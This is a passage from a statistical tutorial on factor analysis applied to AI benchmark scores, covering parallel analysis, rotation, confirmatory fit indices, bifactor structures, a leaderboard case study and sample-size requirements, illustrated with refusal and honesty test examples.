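Horn compared the eigenvalues from the real data with the mean of those from random data, but many analysts now use the 95th percentile instead. *Risky Business* notes that comparisons of the two thresholds have not clearly shown the percentile to be better, although it does reduce overcounting. Because the stricter threshold makes a one-factor result more likely, someone claiming a single factor should report the number of factors found under both thresholds.

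### When a strong factor hides weaker ones

Parallel analysis can miss a real factor when another factor is much stronger. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) calls this shadowing and gives students' overall ability in educational tests as an example of a factor large enough to cause it. Shuffling the values within each column leaves each metric's total variance unchanged, so the strong factor's variance becomes part of the simulated noise. That raises the threshold for every later factor.

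The two pairs of refusal and honesty tests show how this happens. The table gives the eigenvalues that each kind of data would have in a very large sample:

| Data | Diagonal | Largest | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs of tests | 1s | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Unrelated tests | 1s | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two pairs of tests | Communalities | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated tests | Communalities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
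| One factor with the same mean correlation | 1s | 2.6 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

In the two-pair data, the first component accounts for 2.6 of the 4 units of variance, leaving 1.4 for the other three. In unrelated data, the first component accounts for little more than 1, leaving nearly 3 for the others. In any finite sample, chance pushes the second eigenvalue of unrelated data slightly above 1 on average, which is higher than the two-pair data's second eigenvalue of 1.0. Component-based parallel analysis therefore keeps one factor when there are two.

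The factor-based version, with communalities on the diagonal, compares 0.8 with a value near 0 and keeps both. This is one reason the two versions can disagree. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the factor-based version kept three factors and the component-based version kept two. The *fa.parallel* function in the R package *psych* reports both counts, as *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) demonstrates.

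Neither version is always better. Component-based parallel analysis has often been more accurate in simulations, but those simulations usually have several metrics for each factor. If the example had five refusal tests and five honesty tests with the same correlations, the second eigenvalue would be 2.2, and the component-based version would easily find the second factor in a table of 100 models. Shadowing is a greater danger when a table has only two or three metrics for each suspected factor, as tables of safety benchmarks often do.

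To test for a second factor, revised parallel analysis simulates comparison data from a one-factor model fitted to the real data, rather than from a model with no factors. In the example, one-factor data would have a second eigenvalue of about 0.47 plus some sampling error, well below the real value of 1.0. A related method by Ruscio and Roche, which *semanticfa* (2026) adapts, simulates data with different numbers of factors and measures how well each number reproduces the full set of real eigenvalues.

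Dobriban and Owen instead subtract the estimated first factor from the data and look for further factors in what is left, which they call deflation. Deflation reduces shadowing but can overcount factors, because removing each factor lowers the threshold for the next. On a dataset of human genomes, they judged that both ordinary parallel analysis and the deflated version found too many factors. A version with a higher threshold gave a more plausible but conservative count.

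### How other rules compare

The eigenvalue-above-one rule keeps every component that carries more variance than a single metric. It ignores sampling error, so it usually keeps too many. The scree plot shows the eigenvalues in order, and the analyst keeps the components before the "elbow" where the curve flattens. The minimum average partial test removes components one at a time and keeps the number that leaves the smallest average squared correlation between the metrics' residuals. It can fail when there are few metrics. In the two-pair example, removing the first component raises that average from 0.32 to 0.40, so the test keeps no factors.

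Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper (2021), in *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention*, tested these rules on simulated data with 20 metrics, three main factors and 200 minor ones that an analyst would want to ignore. They also tested exploratory graph analysis, which draws a network of the metrics' partial correlations and counts the clusters. The table shows how often each rule found exactly three factors when the main factors correlated at 0.5. The main factors explained 60% to 80% of the variance in each "strong" metric and 20% to 40% in each "weak" one.

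| Rule | Strong metrics, 100 cases | Strong metrics, 1,000 cases | Weak metrics, 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue above one | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Scree plot (automated) | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Minimum average partial | 25% | 34% | 9% |
| Parallel analysis, 95th percentile | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Revised parallel analysis, 95th percentile | 95% | 57% | 18% |
| Exploratory graph analysis | 96% | 99% | 30% |

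The scree result matters most for judging a one-factor claim. With strong metrics and correlated factors, the automated scree rule undercounted by almost two factors on average, so it typically reported one factor when there were three. It was right about 85% of the time when the factors were uncorrelated. Several correlated factors, like a single factor, would produce a sharp elbow after the first eigenvalue.

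Parallel analysis did well with strong metrics but found about two factors too many with weak ones. The revised version got worse in larger samples, probably because more data made the minor factors detectable. No rule was reliable with weak metrics and 100 cases, and many tables of AI models cover fewer than 100 models.

Cosemans and colleagues also simulated pass-or-fail data, which an analyst would have if each column were a single prompt. Ordinary correlations gave better factor counts than the tetrachoric correlations that many textbooks recommend for such data. Tetrachoric correlations estimate how strongly two continuous traits would correlate if each pass or fail marked only whether a trait exceeded a threshold. With strong, correlated factors, 100 cases and a 75–25 split between the two outcomes, parallel analysis found the right number of factors 98% of the time using ordinary correlations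 and 86% using tetrachoric ones.

The rules can disagree just as much on real datasets. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026), the eigenvalue-above-one rule gave eight factors, parallel analysis gave six, and the scree plot gave two, which the researchers adopted. In *PREVis* (2024), a study of how readable people find charts, the scree plot had a clear elbow after one factor, but parallel analysis gave about five. The researchers then checked whether solutions with two to five factors made conceptual sense. An analyst who reports only the rule that gave one factor leaves out information the reader needs.

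### Rotation and reading the loadings

With two or more factors, many different sets of loadings reproduce the same correlations. Rotation means choosing among them, usually to make each metric load strongly on one factor and weakly on the rest. An orthogonal rotation, such as varimax, keeps the factors uncorrelated. An oblique rotation, such as oblimin, lets them correlate. For the two pairs of tests, the options are:

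| | Unrotated | Orthogonal | Oblique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal tests: loadings on factors A and B | 0.77 and 0.45 | 0.86 and 0.23 | 0.89 and 0 |
| Honesty tests: loadings on factors A and B | 0.77 and −0.45 | 0.23 and 0.86 | 0 and 0.89 |
| Correlation between the factors | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

All three solutions fit the correlations perfectly, so fit can't show which is right. Whenever all the correlations in a table are positive, the first unrotated factor has loadings of the same sign on every metric. In the unrotated solution here, all four tests load at 0.77 on factor A, which looks like a general factor, but their shared sign adds no evidence beyond the positive correlations themselves.

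Oblique rotation is the safer default because it allows the factors to correlate without requiring them to. If they are unrelated, the estimated correlation will be near zero and the loadings will be close to those from orthogonal rotation. Orthogonal rotation forces the factors to be uncorrelated, so when they are related, it gives metrics small loadings on factors they don't depend on, such as the 0.23 in the table. The estimated correlation is also evidence about a one-factor claim, because two factors that correlate near 1 are hard to distinguish from one.

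Choosing the wrong rotation can also change which metrics are kept. The value alignment scale paper used varimax, while acknowledging that uncorrelated factors were a strong assumption, and dropped questions that loaded above 0.20 on a second factor. By that standard, all four tests in the example would be dropped under orthogonal rotation and kept under oblique rotation. The paper dropped 56 of its 103 original questions under this rule, some of them possibly because the factors were correlated.

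After an oblique rotation, a loading measures how much a metric depends on a factor when the other factors are held constant, so it can differ from the correlation between the two. The refusal tests have a loading of 0 on the honesty factor but still correlate with it at about 0.45, because they have a loading of 0.89 on their own factor and the two factors correlate at 0.5. A table of loadings is therefore incomplete without the correlations between factors.

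Analysts usually name a factor after what its highest-loading metrics seem to have in common, so they need to check what else those metrics share. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* names one factor "contextual harm" based on the two benchmarks that define it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC. These are also the only two of the paper's eight benchmarks scored by matching text strings in the response, so the factor could partly reflect the scoring method.

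## Comparing one factor with rival structures

An analyst using exploratory factor analysis looks for a structure in the scores, whereas one using confirmatory factor analysis specifies candidate structures first and then checks which one implies correlations closest to those observed. Confirmatory analysis tests a one-factor claim more directly, because the analyst compares the single factor with specific alternatives that could fit better.

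### From a structure to its correlations

A structure specifies which factors each metric depends on, which factors correlate, and whether any errors do. In matrix form, an AI model's scores are:

X = Λη + ε

Here η is a list of factor values instead of a single one. The matrix Λ (capital lambda) contains the loadings, with a row for each metric and a column for each factor, and the structure fixes many of them at zero. Multiplying out and averaging over AI models, as with a single factor, gives the implied covariance matrix:

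Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + E

Φ (phi) contains the correlations between factors, and E contains the error variances. E is zero off its diagonal unless the analyst allows some errors to correlate. With one factor, the formula reduces to the earlier rule that the correlation between two metrics is the product of their loadings.

The earlier table of two refusal tests and two honesty tests came from two factors that correlate at 0.5, with each test loading 0.894 on its own factor. The formula gives a correlation of 0.894 × 0.894 = 0.8 between two tests of the same kind and 0.894 × 0.5 × 0.894 = 0.4 between a refusal test and an honesty test.

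Software then searches for the loadings and factor correlations that bring Σ closest to the observed matrix S. The simplest criterion is the sum of squared differences. By this criterion, the best one-factor fit to the four tests gives every test a loading of 0.73 and predicts a correlation of 0.53 between every pair. That is 0.27 too low for pairs of the same kind and 0.13 too high for pairs of different kinds.

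Most software uses maximum likelihood instead, which chooses the values that make the observed scores most probable. For normally distributed scores, this means minimizing:

F = ln|Σ| − ln|S| + tr(SΣ⁻¹) − p

The vertical bars denote determinants, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and p is the number of metrics. F is zero when Σ and S are identical and positive otherwise.

### Four structures and their constraints

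Suppose an analyst has twelve metrics, three each for refusal, honesty, privacy and acceptance of correction. The table shows what four common structures imply for these metrics. In the bifactor row, g is a loading on the general factor and s is a loading on a group factor.

| Structure | Constraint | Correlation within a group | Correlation across groups | Free values | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
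| One factor | All metrics depend on one factor | λ_i λ_j | λ_i λ_j | 12 | 54 |
| Correlated factors | Each metric depends only on its group's factor, and the factors correlate freely | λ_i λ_j | λ_i φ λ_j | 18 | 48 |
| Second-order | As above, but one higher factor produces all the correlations between group factors | λ_i λ_j | λ_i γ_k γ_l λ_j | 16 | 50 |
| Bifactor | Each metric depends on a general factor and a group factor, all uncorrelated | g_i g_j + s_i s_j | g_i g_j | 24 | 42 |

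One factor is the special case of correlated factors in which every factor correlation φ equals 1. The second-order structure applies the one-factor rule to the group factors, so two group factors k and l with loadings γ_k and γ_l (gamma) on the higher factor correlate at γ_k γ_l. The higher factor affects metrics only through the group factors, so a metric that depends strongly on its group factor must also depend strongly on the higher factor. In a bifactor structure, a metric's loadings on the general factor and on its group factor can vary independently.

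### Degrees of freedom

Statisticians call the number of restrictions that data can violate a structure's degrees of freedom. It equals the number of correlations, p(p − 1)/2 for p metrics, minus the number of values the analyst estimates from them. One factor uses p loadings:

| Metrics | Correlations | Loadings | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 28 | 8 | 20 |

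With three metrics, one factor fits almost any positive correlations. Correlations of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, for example, give loadings of 0.82, 0.61 and 0.49. One factor can fail only when the correlations require an impossible loading. With correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, one squared loading would have to be 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.3, or 2.13, which is above the maximum of 1. With four metrics, the two degrees of freedom are two equations between products of correlations, which statisticians also write as tetrads.

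With three group factors, a second-order model fits exactly as well as a model with freely correlated factors, because it has three second-order loadings to reproduce three correlations. An analyst needs at least four group factors to use model fit as evidence for or against a higher-order factor.

### Measuring the misfit

The chi-square statistic multiplies the misfit by the sample size:

χ² = (N − 1)F

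N is the number of AI models. If the structure is correct and N is large enough, χ² averages about the number of degrees of freedom. A much larger value is evidence against the structure.

Suppose four refusal tests load at 0.7 on one factor, four honesty tests load at 0.7 on another, and the two factors correlate at 0.8. Tests of the same kind then correlate at 0.49 and tests of different kinds at 0.39. The best single factor predicts a correlation of 0.43 for every pair, which gives a maximum-likelihood discrepancy F of 0.159. With 100 AI models, χ² averages about 20 + 99 × 0.159, or 36, and the usual 5% threshold for 20 degrees of freedom is 31.4. Many samples would fall below the threshold, so the test would often miss the second factor.

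Comparing the one-factor and two-factor structures directly is a more sensitive test than checking only whether one factor fits. The two-factor model has one extra parameter, the correlation between the factors. Adding it lowers χ² by about 17 on average, which exceeds the threshold of 3.84 for one extra parameter.

With thousands of cases the difficulty reverses. Goretzko, Siemund and Sterner (2023), in *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis*, note that exact fit hardly ever holds for real data, so a large enough sample rejects almost any structure. Researchers therefore also report indices of how large the misfit is:

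- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the misfit per degree of freedom, √((χ² − df) / ((N − 1) df)), or zero if χ² is below df. Lower is better.
- The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀), where the zeros mark a baseline in which no metrics correlate. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.
- The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical difference between an observed and a predicted correlation. Lower is better.

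To choose among structures, analysts also use two information criteria, which add a penalty for each of the d estimated values. L is the likelihood, the probability density of the observed scores under the fitted structure:

AIC = 2d − 2 ln L

BIC = d ln N − 2 ln L

Lower is better for both. With 100 AI models, each extra value costs 2 points on AIC and 4.6 on BIC.

These measures can favour different structures. Kearns fitted five factors to the transformed task scores described earlier, with and without model size as a cause of the factors. CFI and RMSEA were better without size (0.984 and 0.062, against 0.978 and 0.068), while AIC and BIC were each more than 3,000 points better with it. This is probably because the structure with size must also reproduce size's correlations with the 19 tasks. It predicted the tasks better but reproduced the larger set of correlations less well.

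Held-out likelihood measures overfitting directly. The analyst estimates the structure on some AI models, then computes the average log-likelihood of the other models' scores. Extra loadings that only match chance patterns in the first group worsen predictions for the second. Closely related models should stay on the same side of the split, because a held-out near-copy of a model used for estimation is not a new test.

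### Conventional cutoffs and their problems

In 1999, Hu and Bentler proposed the most widely used cutoffs. They counted fit as relatively good when CFI is close to 0.95 or above, SRMR is close to 0.08 or below, and RMSEA is close to 0.06 or below. They recommended using two indices together and warned that RMSEA too often rejects correct structures in small samples. This warning is relevant here because most tables of AI safety scores are small.

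Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023), in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, point out that these cutoffs came from simulations of three factors with five metrics each. The simulated errors were omitted correlations between factors and omitted loadings on a second factor. A one-factor structure has no second factor, so neither error can occur in it.

The indices also depend on things other than whether the structure is right, especially the size of the loadings. In the eight-test example, one factor is wrong because refusal and honesty correlate at only 0.8. Lowering every loading from 0.7 to 0.4 leaves that error unchanged, but in a very large sample the indices would be:

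| Index | Loadings of 0.7 | Loadings of 0.4 | Conventional cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | 0.089 | 0.021 | 0.06 or below |
| CFI | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.95 or above |
| SRMR | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.08 or below |

The wrong structure fails on two of the three indices when loadings are 0.7 but passes on all three when they are 0.4, because poor measurement shrinks all the correlations and therefore the differences between them. A one-factor claim can therefore look better supported when the metrics are less reliable.

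Fit indices also depend on the estimation method. According to Groskurth and colleagues, diagonally weighted least squares, a common choice for pass-or-fail data, generally gives better CFI and RMSEA values than maximum likelihood, whether the structure is right or wrong.

Daniel McNeish and Melissa Wolf developed dynamic cutoffs, which simulate data that resemble the analyst's own. As Goretzko and colleagues describe it, the procedure works as follows:

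1. Take the fitted loadings and the actual sample size.
2. Add something that the structure leaves out. For a one-factor structure, this can be a correlation between two errors.
3. Simulate many tables from the altered structure, fit the original structure to each, and record the fit indices.
4. Do the same with tables simulated from the original structure.
5. Look for a cutoff that rejects the original structure in at least 95% of the altered tables and accepts it in at least 95% of the unaltered ones.

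Sometimes no such cutoff exists, especially when the sample is small and the metrics are unreliable. The analyst then knows that the index cannot separate the two structures in that table, which a fixed cutoff would not reveal. Whether a cutoff exists still depends on how large an alteration the analyst chose in step 2.

*The simulation-cum-ROC approach* (2025) reviews four ways to generate tailored cutoffs for model fit. Some tailored cutoffs grade the fit rather than simply pass or fail it. For example, *Item response theory modelling of the trait emotional intelligence questionnaire-short form* (2025) used simulated thresholds for close, fair and mediocre fit to evaluate a bifactor structure with 30 questions.

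### Residual correlations and modification indices

Unlike a single fit index, residual correlations (the observed correlations minus the predicted ones) show where a structure fails. In the eight-test example, the residuals are about +0.06 between tests of the same kind and −0.04 between tests of different kinds, which suggests two groups.

A modification index estimates how much χ² would fall if the analyst freed one value that the structure fixes at zero, such as the correlation between two errors. The expected parameter change estimates the size and sign that value would then take. A positive change means that two metrics share something beyond the factors, while a negative one means that the factors predict too strong a relationship. *AI Cartography* shows how an omitted trait, such as a tendency to follow the required answer format, leaves correlated errors among all the items it affects.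 A cluster of large modification indices can therefore come from a shared scoring method as well as from duplicate questions.

Using modification indices to repair a one-factor structure is risky. In the table of two refusal and two honesty tests, an analyst could keep one factor and let the errors of the two honesty tests correlate. With loadings of 0.894 for refusal and 0.447 for honesty, and an error correlation of 0.75, this model reproduces every correlation exactly, even though two factors produced the data. Its "general" factor is refusal, and the error correlation accounts for the part of honesty that refusal does not explain. Each group of correlated errors may therefore represent an extra factor.

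Chance also produces large modification indices. A one-factor structure with 37 metrics has 666 possible error correlations, and at the 5% level about 33 of them would look significant even if the structure were correct. An analyst who frees values after seeing the indices needs to confirm the revised structure on new AI models. Psychology studies often don't report whether they did this kind of check. Goretzko and colleagues examined 1,011 structures from 221 studies, and for 24% of the structures, the study did not state whether its sample was new, reused or split.

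### Why bifactor structures tend to fit better

In the twelve-metric example, a bifactor structure can match almost any positive correlations that the general factor leaves unexplained within a group. Each group has three metrics, so there are three leftover correlations, and the group factor has three loadings to fit them. For instance, leftover correlations of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.08 give loadings of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.20. The fit would be equally good whether these correlations came from a real property, similar prompts or chance. All 42 of the structure's degrees of freedom come from correlations between metrics in different groups.

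The correlated-factors structure is less flexible than the bifactor structure. Its single set of loadings must explain the correlations both within and across groups, so accommodating an unusual correlation between two refusal tests worsens the fit elsewhere. Real data contain such irregularities, which gives the bifactor structure an advantage in fit even when the correlated-factors structure is closer to the truth.

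A bifactor structure can also produce a general factor from data that had none. If each of the two refusal and two honesty tests loads 0.632 on a general factor and 0.632 on its group's factor, the predicted correlations are 0.4 across groups and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 within them. Two factors that correlate at 0.5 produce exactly the same correlations. An analyst could therefore report either a general factor of alignment or distinct but related factors for refusal and honesty, and could not use any fit index to choose between them.

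### How much weight the general factor carries

If an analyst does adopt a bifactor structure, two statistics describe how important its general factor is. Omega hierarchical is the share of variance in the total score that comes from the general factor:

ω_h = (sum of g_i)² / (sum of all entries in the correlation matrix)

Explained common variance (ECV) is the general factor's share of the variance that all the factors explain:

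ECV = (sum of g_i²) / (sum of g_i² + sum of s_i²)

For the four refusal and honesty tests, the general loadings add up to 2.53, which squares to 6.4. The entries of the correlation matrix add up to 10.4, so ω_h is 6.4/10.4, or 0.62. Cronbach's alpha for the same tests is higher, at 0.82, because it also includes variance from the group factors. The gap is wider in the earlier example of twenty metrics in two unrelated blocks, where alpha is 0.89 and ω_h is 0.

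ECV for the four tests is 0.5, since the general and group loadings are equal. If the analyst adds eight more pairs of tests with the same loadings, each pair measuring a different behaviour, ECV stays at 0.5. But ω_h rises to 0.89, because the ten group factors largely average out in the total while the general factor adds up across all the tests. A high ω_h supports using the total as a measure of the general factor, but it doesn't show that the individual behaviours are unimportant. A developer who cares about one of them still needs a separate score for it.

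Both statistics assume that the bifactor structure is correct. They can be high for correlated factors with no general cause behind them.

### Six structures tested on a public leaderboard

*AI Cartography*, by Michael Hardy and colleagues, reports the largest comparison of this kind on AI benchmarks. It uses 4,287 submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available language models. The leaderboard's six benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH Level 5), mixed hard reasoning tasks (BBH), multi-step reasoning about stories (MuSR) and following instructions (IFEval). These benchmarks test capability, so the results are relevant to the method but not directly to safety.

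The researchers analyzed answers to individual questions instead of benchmark totals. The benchmarks together have more than 20,000 questions, too many to fit at once, so the researchers drew a small random set from each benchmark, fitted every structure to the same questions, and repeated this 400 times. If a structure does well across the repetitions, its result does not depend on a few questions that happened to favor it.

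The comparison included the four structures described above and two others. One gives each benchmark its own factor and allows no correlations between these factors. The other, a correlated bifactor structure, lets the benchmark factors correlate with one another but not with the general factor.

The team added two checks against overfitting. First, they measured how well each fitted structure predicted held-out answers, using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Second, they shuffled which questions belonged to which benchmark and refitted the structures. If the benchmark groupings carry real information, shuffling them should make the fit much worse.

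| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | CFI with shuffled labels | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| One factor | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Second-order | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The one-factor model would pass the conventional RMSEA cutoff, but all six structures would fail the cutoffs for CFI and SRMR. The best SRMR value was 0.096. The researchers caution that the cutoffs come from samples of 200 to 500 cases with fewer than 30 items, while their samples had thousands of cases.

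Shuffling the labels shows how much a structure's flexibility contributes to its fit. A bifactor structure with meaningless groups still had a CFI of 0.80, against 0.76 for one factor, so nearly half of the bifactor structure's CFI advantage over one factor did not depend on the real groups. On RMSEA, which adjusts for the extra loadings, the shuffled bifactor structure was almost the same as one factor (0.058 against 0.059), while the bifactor structure with the real groups had an RMSEA of 0.049. The clearest sign that flexibility can inflate CFI is that the correlated bifactor structure had a higher CFI with shuffled labels than any other structure had with the correct ones.

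The correlated bifactor structure also had the best AIC and BIC in every repetition, yet its held-out AUC was only 0.77. According to the researchers, flexible structures absorb patterns in the correlations that are unrelated to how abilities are organized and don't help predict new answers. With thousands of AI models, even small patterns like these can raise the likelihood enough to outweigh the penalties in AIC and BIC.

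Overfitting may explain only part of the gap in AUC between correlated factors (0.73) and the second-order structure (0.94). The two have nearly the same in-sample fit, and correlated factors need only nine more values, which should cause little overfitting in samples of about 3,000 models. Unstable estimates of the models' factor scores could also have lowered the AUC.

The researchers preferred the ordinary bifactor structure, which combined good in-sample fit with an AUC of 0.95. This result is good evidence against a single factor alone, which reached 0.90. It is weaker evidence for a general factor, because independent factors also reached 0.95. An AI model's other answers on a benchmark predict its next answer on that benchmark well, so a structure can score highly on this test even if it wrongly assumes that the benchmarks are unrelated. The evidence against independent factors is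 their poor fit to the correlations across benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that bifactor structures tend to exaggerate general factors and absorb correlated errors in human data, and that nobody has established whether they do so in data from language models.

The general factor was closely related to model size. In an analysis that controlled for who submitted each model and how it was tuned, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units, and this slope was very stable across the sampled question sets. The only other factor that rose substantially with size was the one specific to MMLU-Pro, which rose by 0.52 units. Ranking models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average gave a similar order overall (rank correlation 0.86), but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

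Modification indices showed that, in every structure, some questions remained correlated after accounting for the factors. The structures generally underestimated the relationships between questions from different benchmarks. The main exception was MuSR and IFEval, where they predicted too strong a positive relationship. Training may explain this exception, since models that used a chat template, a standard format for conversations, scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval and 1.03 units lower on the one specific to MuSR. The same practice can apparently help one behaviour and harm another, which is difficult to represent with only positive loadings on shared factors.

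Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variance in benchmark scores. The account that submitted the model, grouped with details such as whether the model was still available, accounted for about 9%, more than the model's architecture (4%) and its type of tuning or deployment (2%) combined. Contributors differ in their training data, methods and computing budgets, so the 9% is partly a real difference between models, but it also means that models from the same contributor tend to have similar scores. Many submissions are also fine-tuned or merged versions of a few base models, so fit statistics that treat each submission as independent overstate the evidence.

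## How many models are needed

The sample size in a factor analysis of safety scores is the number of AI models, because each model adds one row to the data table. More prompts make the scores in a row more precise but don't add rows. Petrova and Burden wrote 904 test scenarios and tested 24 models, so their sample size is 24.

Suppose two metrics correlate at 0.54 in a sample of 24 independent models. To find the range of true correlations compatible with that result, we can use a transformation by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

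z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

A correlation of 0.54 gives z = 0.604. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.218 for 24 models, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.176 to 1.032. Converting z back to a correlation gives an interval of 0.17 to 0.77, which means the two metrics could share anywhere from 3% to 60% of their variance. With 134 independent models, the interval for the correlation is 0.41 to 0.65.

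Those intervals assume perfectly reliable scores. If both metrics had a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation would shrink to about 0.38, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.68. Running nearly four times as many prompts would raise both reliabilities to 0.9, and the interval would then run from 0.10 to 0.74. Even with unlimited prompts, it would run from 0.17 to 0.77, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 24 models.

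Adding metrics doesn't make up for having too few models. If every pair of 37 metrics truly correlated at 0.54, a single correlation from 24 models would have a standard error of about 0.15. The mean of all 666 correlations would have a standard error of 0.076, only about half as large, because the correlations all come from the same 24 models and a few unusually good or bad models shift most of them together. Even with unlimited metrics, the standard error of the mean would be 0.073.

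The number of models needed depends on the goal of the analysis. A sample large enough to estimate a factor's loadings well may be far too small to show that a second factor exists. Jackson, Voth and Frey (2013) therefore argue that a minimum sample size should also take into account how likely the analysis is to reject the factor model.

### Estimating the loadings

In *Sample Size in Factor Analysis*, MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues (1999) found rules of thumb recommending at least 100, 200 or 250 cases (here, models), or from 3 to 10 cases per variable (here, metric). They argue that no such rule can work, because the number of models needed depends on how strongly the metrics reflect the factors.

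Their explanation starts from the errors in the factor model. These errors are independent across all possible AI models, but in any finite sample they correlate slightly by chance. With 60 AI models, the chance correlation between two errors is typically about 0.13 in either direction. Its effect on the correlation between two metrics depends on how much of each metric's variance is error. If the factors explain 80% of each metric's variance, the chance correlation is multiplied by 0.2 and shifts the metrics' correlation by about 0.03. If the factors explain only 30%, it is multiplied by 0.7 and the shift is about 0.09. Chance correlations between errors and factors add to the problem in a similar way.

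MacCallum and colleagues tested this reasoning on simulated data. They used three structures (10 metrics with three factors, 20 with three, and 20 with seven), three levels of communality, and samples of 60, 100, 200 and 400. They drew 100 samples for each of the 36 combinations and compared the estimated loadings with the true ones.

With three factors, 60 cases gave good estimates when communalities were high (0.6 to 0.8) or mixed (0.2 to 0.8). With seven factors, 100 cases were enough at those levels. When all communalities were low (0.2 to 0.4), 200 cases were enough for three factors, but even 400 were too few for seven. Communality accounted for 41% of the variation in how well the analysis recovered the factors, and sample size accounted for 15%.

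Small samples also made some analyses fail. With seven factors, low communalities and 60 cases, only about 4% of samples produced a usable solution. In the rest, the estimation either did not converge or gave a metric a negative error variance, which is impossible.

The same simulations show why "ten cases per variable" is a poor rule. Increasing the number of metrics from 10 to 20, with three factors and the same number of cases, halved the cases per metric. Yet the estimates were at least as good, and better when communalities were low. A researcher with 100 models and 37 metrics could satisfy the rule by deleting 27 metrics, but this would usually make the factor harder to estimate.

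De Winter, Dodou and Wieringa (2009), in *Exploratory factor analysis with small sample sizes*, found that results could be reliable with well under 50 cases if loadings were high and there were few factors and many metrics. They varied these three conditions, then added complications such as correlated factors and uneven loadings. A single strong factor behind many safety metrics would meet all three conditions.

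With only 24 independent models, an analyst could identify the metrics that load most strongly on the factor but could not say much about the weak ones. Even if the analyst could observe the factor directly, so that each loading was an ordinary correlation, an estimated loading of 0.8 would have a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.91, and an estimated loading of 0.5 would have one from 0.12 to 0.75. Having to infer the factor from the metrics can only add uncertainty.

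Wolf and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest samples that gave nearly unbiased estimates, few impossible solutions and enough power to detect the parameters. These samples ranged from 30 to 460 cases. *Measurement equivalence of child feeding and eating measures* (Perez, Ohrt and colleagues, 2018) reports that, for one factor with loadings of 0.5, Wolf's team needed 190 cases with three or four metrics but only 90 with six or eight. *Three-Factor Structure of the eHealth Literacy Scale* reports that three factors with fewer than four metrics each needed at least 150 cases, even with loadings of 0.8.

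### Counting the factors

MacCallum and colleagues always used the correct number of factors in their simulations. They expected that samples good enough to recover the loadings would usually also be good enough to determine the number of factors, but they left that question open.

In the simulations by Cosemans and colleagues described earlier, 100 cases were plenty for parallel analysis when the metrics were strong but far too few when they were weak. For some structures, no sample is large enough, because a strong factor keeps the method from detecting a weaker one. In the earlier example of four refusal and four honesty tests, with loadings of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.8 between the factors, the second eigenvalue is only 0.90, so component-based parallel analysis would miss the honesty factor even with 10,000 models.

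Another common method is more likely to produce a one-factor result when the sample is smaller. TIBCO's *Example 3*, a page from a statistics software manual, describes starting with one factor and adding more, one at a time, until a chi-square test no longer rejects the hypothesis that the factors fit perfectly. Two factors produced the data in the eight-test example, but with 24 independent models, the test would reject one factor in only about 15% of samples. The analyst would wrongly report a single factor in the other 85%.

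The power of this test also depends on communality. In *Power as a function of communality in factor analysis* (online 2013), Schönemann showed that with realistic communalities, the test rarely detected anything at 30 cases and still had poor power at 100. He also showed that a report of "considerable power even when the sample size is only 10" was based on a simulation with much higher communalities than real studies find.

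An alternative is to choose the number of factors that best predicts cases left out of the fitting. In a large simulation, *Estimating the Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2024) found that this method slightly outperformed parallel analysis and other methods. It still requires an adequate sample.

### Rejecting a wrong one-factor model

Power is the chance that a test rejects a wrong model. MacCallum, Browne and Sugawara (1996) showed how to calculate it without specifying the correct model. The analyst only has to specify how badly the tested model fits, using RMSEA, a measure of misfit per degree of freedom.

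Their method treats an RMSEA of 0.05 or less as acceptable and asks how often the test would reject a model whose true RMSEA is 0.08. Misfit raises the average chi-square above the degrees of freedom (df) by:

(N − 1) × df × RMSEA²

With eight metrics, a test of the one-factor model needs 435 independent AI models to have 80% power to distinguish a true RMSEA of 0.08 from one of 0.05. The one-factor model has 20 degrees of freedom, so chi-square averages 20 when the model fits exactly. With 435 AI models, an RMSEA of 0.05 raises that average by 434 × 20 × 0.05², or about 22, to 42. An RMSEA of 0.08 raises it by about 56, to 76. Chi-square exceeds 62 in 5% of samples if the true RMSEA is 0.05 and in 80% if it is 0.08.

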